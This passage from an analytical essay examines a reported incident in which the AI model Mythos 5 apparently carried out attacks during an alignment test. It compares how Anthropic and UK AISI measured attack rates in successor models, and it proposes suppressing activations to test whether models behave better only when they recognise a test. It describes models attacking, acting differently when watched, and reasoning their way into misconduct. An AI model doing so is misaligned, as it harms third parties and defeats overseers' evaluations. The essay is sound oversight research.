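Both teams found the highest rate in Mythos 5, by a wide margin, but they differ greatly on how much better its successors are. Anthropic's rate for Opus 5 is a little over a third of its rate for Mythos 5, while the institute's is a sixtieth. The stricter measure probably explains much of this gap, and the scenarios also differed. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because the model ran out of context space in 153 of 200 runs.

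The low figures also depend on where a run begins. When the institute restarted runs from the middle of the July attack, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 all frequently continued it. When Anthropic started replays from early points, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of them. Newer models seem much less likely to start such an attack than to continue one already in their history.

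XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a disagreement about why the newer models are less likely to start one. According to the article, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. "Disagreement" is a little strong, because Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't confidently credit the improvement to training. They don't claim that awareness of being tested explains it.

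They have good reason to be cautious. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's chain of thought in only 2% of the institute's challenges, but it appeared far more often with the newer Claude models. A model that suspects such a test generally doesn't attack, so it may behave better there than it would elsewhere. A model that believes its surroundings are fake can instead be more likely to attack. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool outputs were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret.

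Simple arithmetic limits how much awareness could explain by itself. Suppose a newer model is exactly as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever it fails to recognise a test, and never attacks when it does recognise one. If it recognises a proportion q of the tests, its attack rate will be

(1 − q) × 60%

For awareness alone to explain the fall, Opus 5 would have to recognise more than 98% of the tests (q) to reach its rate of 1%, and Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise 99.5%. If the models recognised 90%, their rate would be 6%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the fall. A mixture of the two causes therefore seems more likely than awareness alone.

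Counting the suspicions written in the chain of thought can't determine q, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found unwritten suspicion in about 29% of test transcripts from the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has also said that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being evaluated and didn't always put it into words. If so, Mythos 5 may have attacked in many runs where it suspected a test, and its successors would differ from it partly in how they respond to that suspicion.

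Anthropic's retraining experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because training on extra alignment environments might improve a model's behaviour or its ability to recognise simulated tests.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers need to change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping everything else the same. They can't just compare runs where the model happened to mention a test with runs where it didn't, because a model that thinks carefully about the rules may also be more likely to think about tests.

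Investigators with access to the weights could find the activations that represent the model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress them, and rerun the institute's challenges on both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1's attack rate should rise from 0.3% towards 60% if awareness explains the improvement, and stay low if training does. They would also need to suppress unrelated activations equally strongly, to check that the interference itself wasn't causing the change. Anthropic already has the means to do this. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looks for unspoken awareness in activations and studies the effect of suppressing it.

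A high rate after suppression would be easier to interpret than a low one, because a rate that stayed low could mean the researchers had missed some of the activations involved. But a rise could also mislead them if the same activations represent both "this is a test" and "this is forbidden", since suppression would then remove both.

The institute could run a cruder version without the weights by telling Mythos 5 that it is in an alignment test. If Mythos 5 still attacked in about 60% of runs, awareness of being tested could not by itself explain its successors' restraint. They would also have to respond to that awareness differently than Mythos 5 does.

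Making the tests more realistic would be of limited help. In separate research, UK AISI improved its test software until models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run in it from real use. But when asked, the models could still identify alignment tests from the content of the task. A task that pairs an impossible assignment with a forbidden shortcut, for example, is fairly easy to recognize as a test.

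### How much the agreement is worth

TWA 800 left only one set of wreckage, so anyone who doubted the NTSB's account had to rely on the same pieces. Two teams investigating an AI incident can each copy the transcript and experiment on it as often as they like, so a second opinion is much easier to get. Its value depends on whether the second team could have avoided the first team's mistakes.

Suppose each team's tests would point to motivated reasoning 90% of the time if Mythos 5 really does it, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. One positive result multiplies the odds by 3, and two independent ones multiply them by 9. But suppose the second team would repeat the first team's error 80% of the time. Its result then multiplies the odds by only

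0.90 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.1

and the total is about 3.4, hardly better than one team alone.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent. The two teams ran their own experiments but shared and discussed their findings along the way. Both used Claude models to simulate the outside world's responses and relied on language models to classify the results. The institute ran its experiments in its own version of Petri, an auditing tool first published on Anthropic's website, with Opus 5 as both simulator and grader. If Claude models write simulated websites that look slightly wrong to other Claude models, or if Opus 5 grades a particular kind of reasoning too generously or too harshly, both analyses could contain the same error.

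Some of the agreement is harder to explain by a shared error. The counts of what happened in July come from the original transcripts and don't depend on any simulator. The finding that Mythos 5 rarely abandons an attack came from different edits at different points. Even a fairly poor grader should be able to tell whether a model continues attacking a project or leaves it alone. A shared error is more likely to affect judgements about why the model reasoned as it did.

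Anthropic would benefit if readers blamed the institute's faulty test, and the institute would benefit if they blamed the model. Yet both published findings against their own interests. Anthropic judged its model's conduct severe, and the institute admitted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The claim that training has fixed much of the problem does favour Anthropic, and it is the one conclusion that the institute declined to endorse.

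A third investigation could reduce the overlap. The institute is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR is also investigating the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Those are different incidents, so its conclusions could support or weaken the general account of Mythos 5 without confirming what happened at the institute. For the July incident, METR could help most by repeating the main experiments with a simulator and a grader from another company, and by having people check a random sample of the grades.

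Any outside team needs the developer's cooperation. The institute could run its tests on Mythos 5 only because Anthropic let it switch off the filters and read the full chain of thought. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing. The institute included Mythos 5.1 in its October analysis, after the model was already on the market.
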